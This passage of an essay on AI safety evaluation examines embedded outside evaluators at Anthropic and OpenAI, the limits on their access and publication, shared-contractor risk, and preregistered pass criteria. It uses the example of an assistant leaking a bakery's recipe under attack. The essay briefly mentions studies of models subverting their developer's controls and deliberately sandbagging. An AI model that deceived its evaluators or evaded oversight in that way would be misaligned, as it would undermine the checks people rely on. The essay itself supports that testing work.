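| Makes the decision | NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |

In both AI cases, the outsiders mostly examine evidence that the developer produced, though they can add some of their own. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR interviewed key employees and used its own measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete.

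An outside review of the evidence does not settle whether the threshold is right. Suppose the bakery's developer decides that an attack success rate below 15 per cent is good enough. The rewritten assistant scored 10 per cent, so it passed. It had actually leaked information in 4 of 50 attacks, or 8 per cent, so it would also have passed with a perfect judge. But the bakery, which would lose its recipe, might consider even one leak too many. The test cannot settle how many leaks are acceptable, because that depends on the harm they do, and the test measures only how often they happen.

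### Outside checking in December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The voluntary agreement includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

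Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six researchers got company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

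METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* places SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Even readers of METR's reports may see little of the evidence, as the redactions in its October assessment showed.

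On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks from early December. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

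Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI called METR's assessment less expansive than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

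OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and the investigations but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, although the programme gives outsiders evidence they did not have before.

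Most government testing also depends on the companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute, whose red team prepared the sandbagging models described earlier, is a public body and is not funded by developers' fees. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, while California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A developer cannot simply decline a legally required audit, but it still sets the standard if auditors check only whether it followed its own framework.

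### Money, access, method and publication

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. The most familiar kind of independence is financial. METR says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

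Unpaid evaluators can still depend on a developer, because they need its permission to evaluate its models again. METR also uses the model access it gets from companies to do its own research. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

The evidence evaluators can find depends on what they can access and for how long. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated that attack initially had two days on site, and six in total after being invited back twice.

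Independence of method means that the evaluator chooses the questions, tests and criterion. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the access the two organisations agree on. Transluce addresses the narrower but important question of how well OpenAI's evaluations capture the behaviour they are supposed to measure. For a test with a judge, answering it would mean comparing $J$ with $s$ instead of accepting the judge's verdicts.

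Transluce also faces limits on what it can publish. It has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. If so, the public will learn least about the models in which those risks could first appear.

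Apollo's team may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Evaluators with more access to a model often have less freedom to publish. A university researcher who pays for ordinary use of a model can choose any method and publish any result, but cannot see how the developer trained it. An evaluator embedded with the developer may see the training records but be unable to quote them. The two can partly check each other if the embedded evaluator confirms which of the researcher's findings also appear in the developer's records.

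### The same test from another organisation

According to OpenAI, outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". That depends largely on whether their methods are independent of the developer's. An outside firm that reuses the developer's judge can catch a developer that miscounted or lied, but it will repeat the judge's mistakes. Two organisations would then report the same wrong figure, and customers might trust it more as a result.

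OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations recommends that reports state which claim the test was designed to examine. For the bakery, the claim would be about disclosure of its own recipe. An outside firm that started from that claim would have to ask for the real recipe, and would soon see that the developer's judge had never used it.

One outside tester's mistakes can also affect several developers. In 2026, tests run by the security firm Irregular led to incidents at both Meta and Google. OpenAI has also used the firm, which appears under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, among the outside testers OpenAI listed for the Future of Life Institute (2025). METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

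Suppose each of five developers hires a different contractor, and each contractor has an independent 10 per cent chance of overlooking a certain kind of fault. The chance that all five overlook it is $0.1^5$, or 0.001 per cent. If all five developers hire the same contractor, and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance that it overlooks the fault at all five is 10 per cent. With different contractors, the real chance is probably between these two figures, since contractors read the same research and use similar tools.

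A shared contractor can compare companies on the same terms and use what it learned at one to find problems at another. Sharing also makes sense because few organisations have the necessary skill. Developers could keep these advantages and reduce the risk by having a second contractor inspect a sample of the test environments before anyone runs an agent in them.

### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. Their staff know how they trained the model and where its safeguards are weak, while an outsider could spend much of a six-week visit finding out. The Nuclear Energy Institute gave a similar reason for choosing Wackenhut, which already knew nuclear sites and had experience with mock attacks. The NRC's staff saw another benefit in using mock attackers from the industry, who would return to their plants after two or three years and train the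 guards there.

A developer's staff may think of attacks that no outsider would, which is a strong argument for letting them design attacks. That does not give them special authority over what counts as success or how many successes are acceptable. The nuclear exercises kept these roles separate, so the NRC could use Wackenhut's expertise without letting Wackenhut decide who had won.

A developer can also argue that outsiders would misjudge a system they can only partly see. That may be true, but the developer controls how much outsiders can see, so the argument supports giving them wider access at least as much as it supports self-assessment.

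The danger of publication is harder to answer. Anthropic points out that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. If an evaluator finds a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model, readers of a full report could repeat it. Private sharing is also risky because, as The State of AI notes, anyone who holds a working attack could leak it. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

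Evaluators can reduce this risk by working in the developer's offices and on its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce does at OpenAI. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners are more independent than these evaluators, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or decide which employees the examiners may meet.

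When evidence is confidential, readers also have to trust the evaluator's conclusions without being able to check them. Transluce has agreed to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its findings. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If Transluce finds no problem, readers can then at least tell whether it had the access to look for one.

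### Pass criteria registered with an outside body

A developer can keep its results confidential and still prevent itself from changing the rules afterwards. Before the test, it would deposit a plan with a regulator, a government institute or another body that has no stake in the result. The plan would contain the details that researchers preregister, the pass threshold and what the developer will do if the model fails. After the test, the outside body would compare the results with the plan and publish whether the model had passed.

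This matters because a developer that chooses its scoring rule after seeing the results has several chances to pass. Suppose there are five defensible rules, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe model. If one rule is fixed in advance, the chance of a false pass is 20 per cent. If the developer can pick any of the five afterwards, it is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

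or 67 per cent. Rules that score the same replies will usually agree more often than this, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could not be below 20 per cent.

A developer can keep its test plan private and still show the public that nobody altered it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different string. The developer publishes the string before the test and later shows the file to an auditor, who recalculates the string and checks that it matches. If the file is short, the developer should first add some random text, because otherwise a competitor could discover the plan by trying possible versions until one produced the published string.

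Registration cannot fix a bad criterion, so the outside body also needs a say in what the plan contains. The nuclear industry commented on drafts of the design basis threat, but the NRC made the final decision and kept the details secret. A regulator could handle a model's danger thresholds the same way.

Developers can also release a table of raw verdicts without the replies. Each row would give a code for the goal, the attack type, the attempt number, the judge's verdict and any human label. Outsiders could then recalculate the success rate under a different counting rule, or see whether an improvement came from only one type of attack. To check whether the verdicts are right, they would also need human labels for a random sample of replies, and someone other than the developer should draw that sample.

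At the bakery, an employee with the recipe could label all 100 replies from the two tests in an afternoon. The published table would show that real leaks had risen, but it would not reveal any of the recipe.
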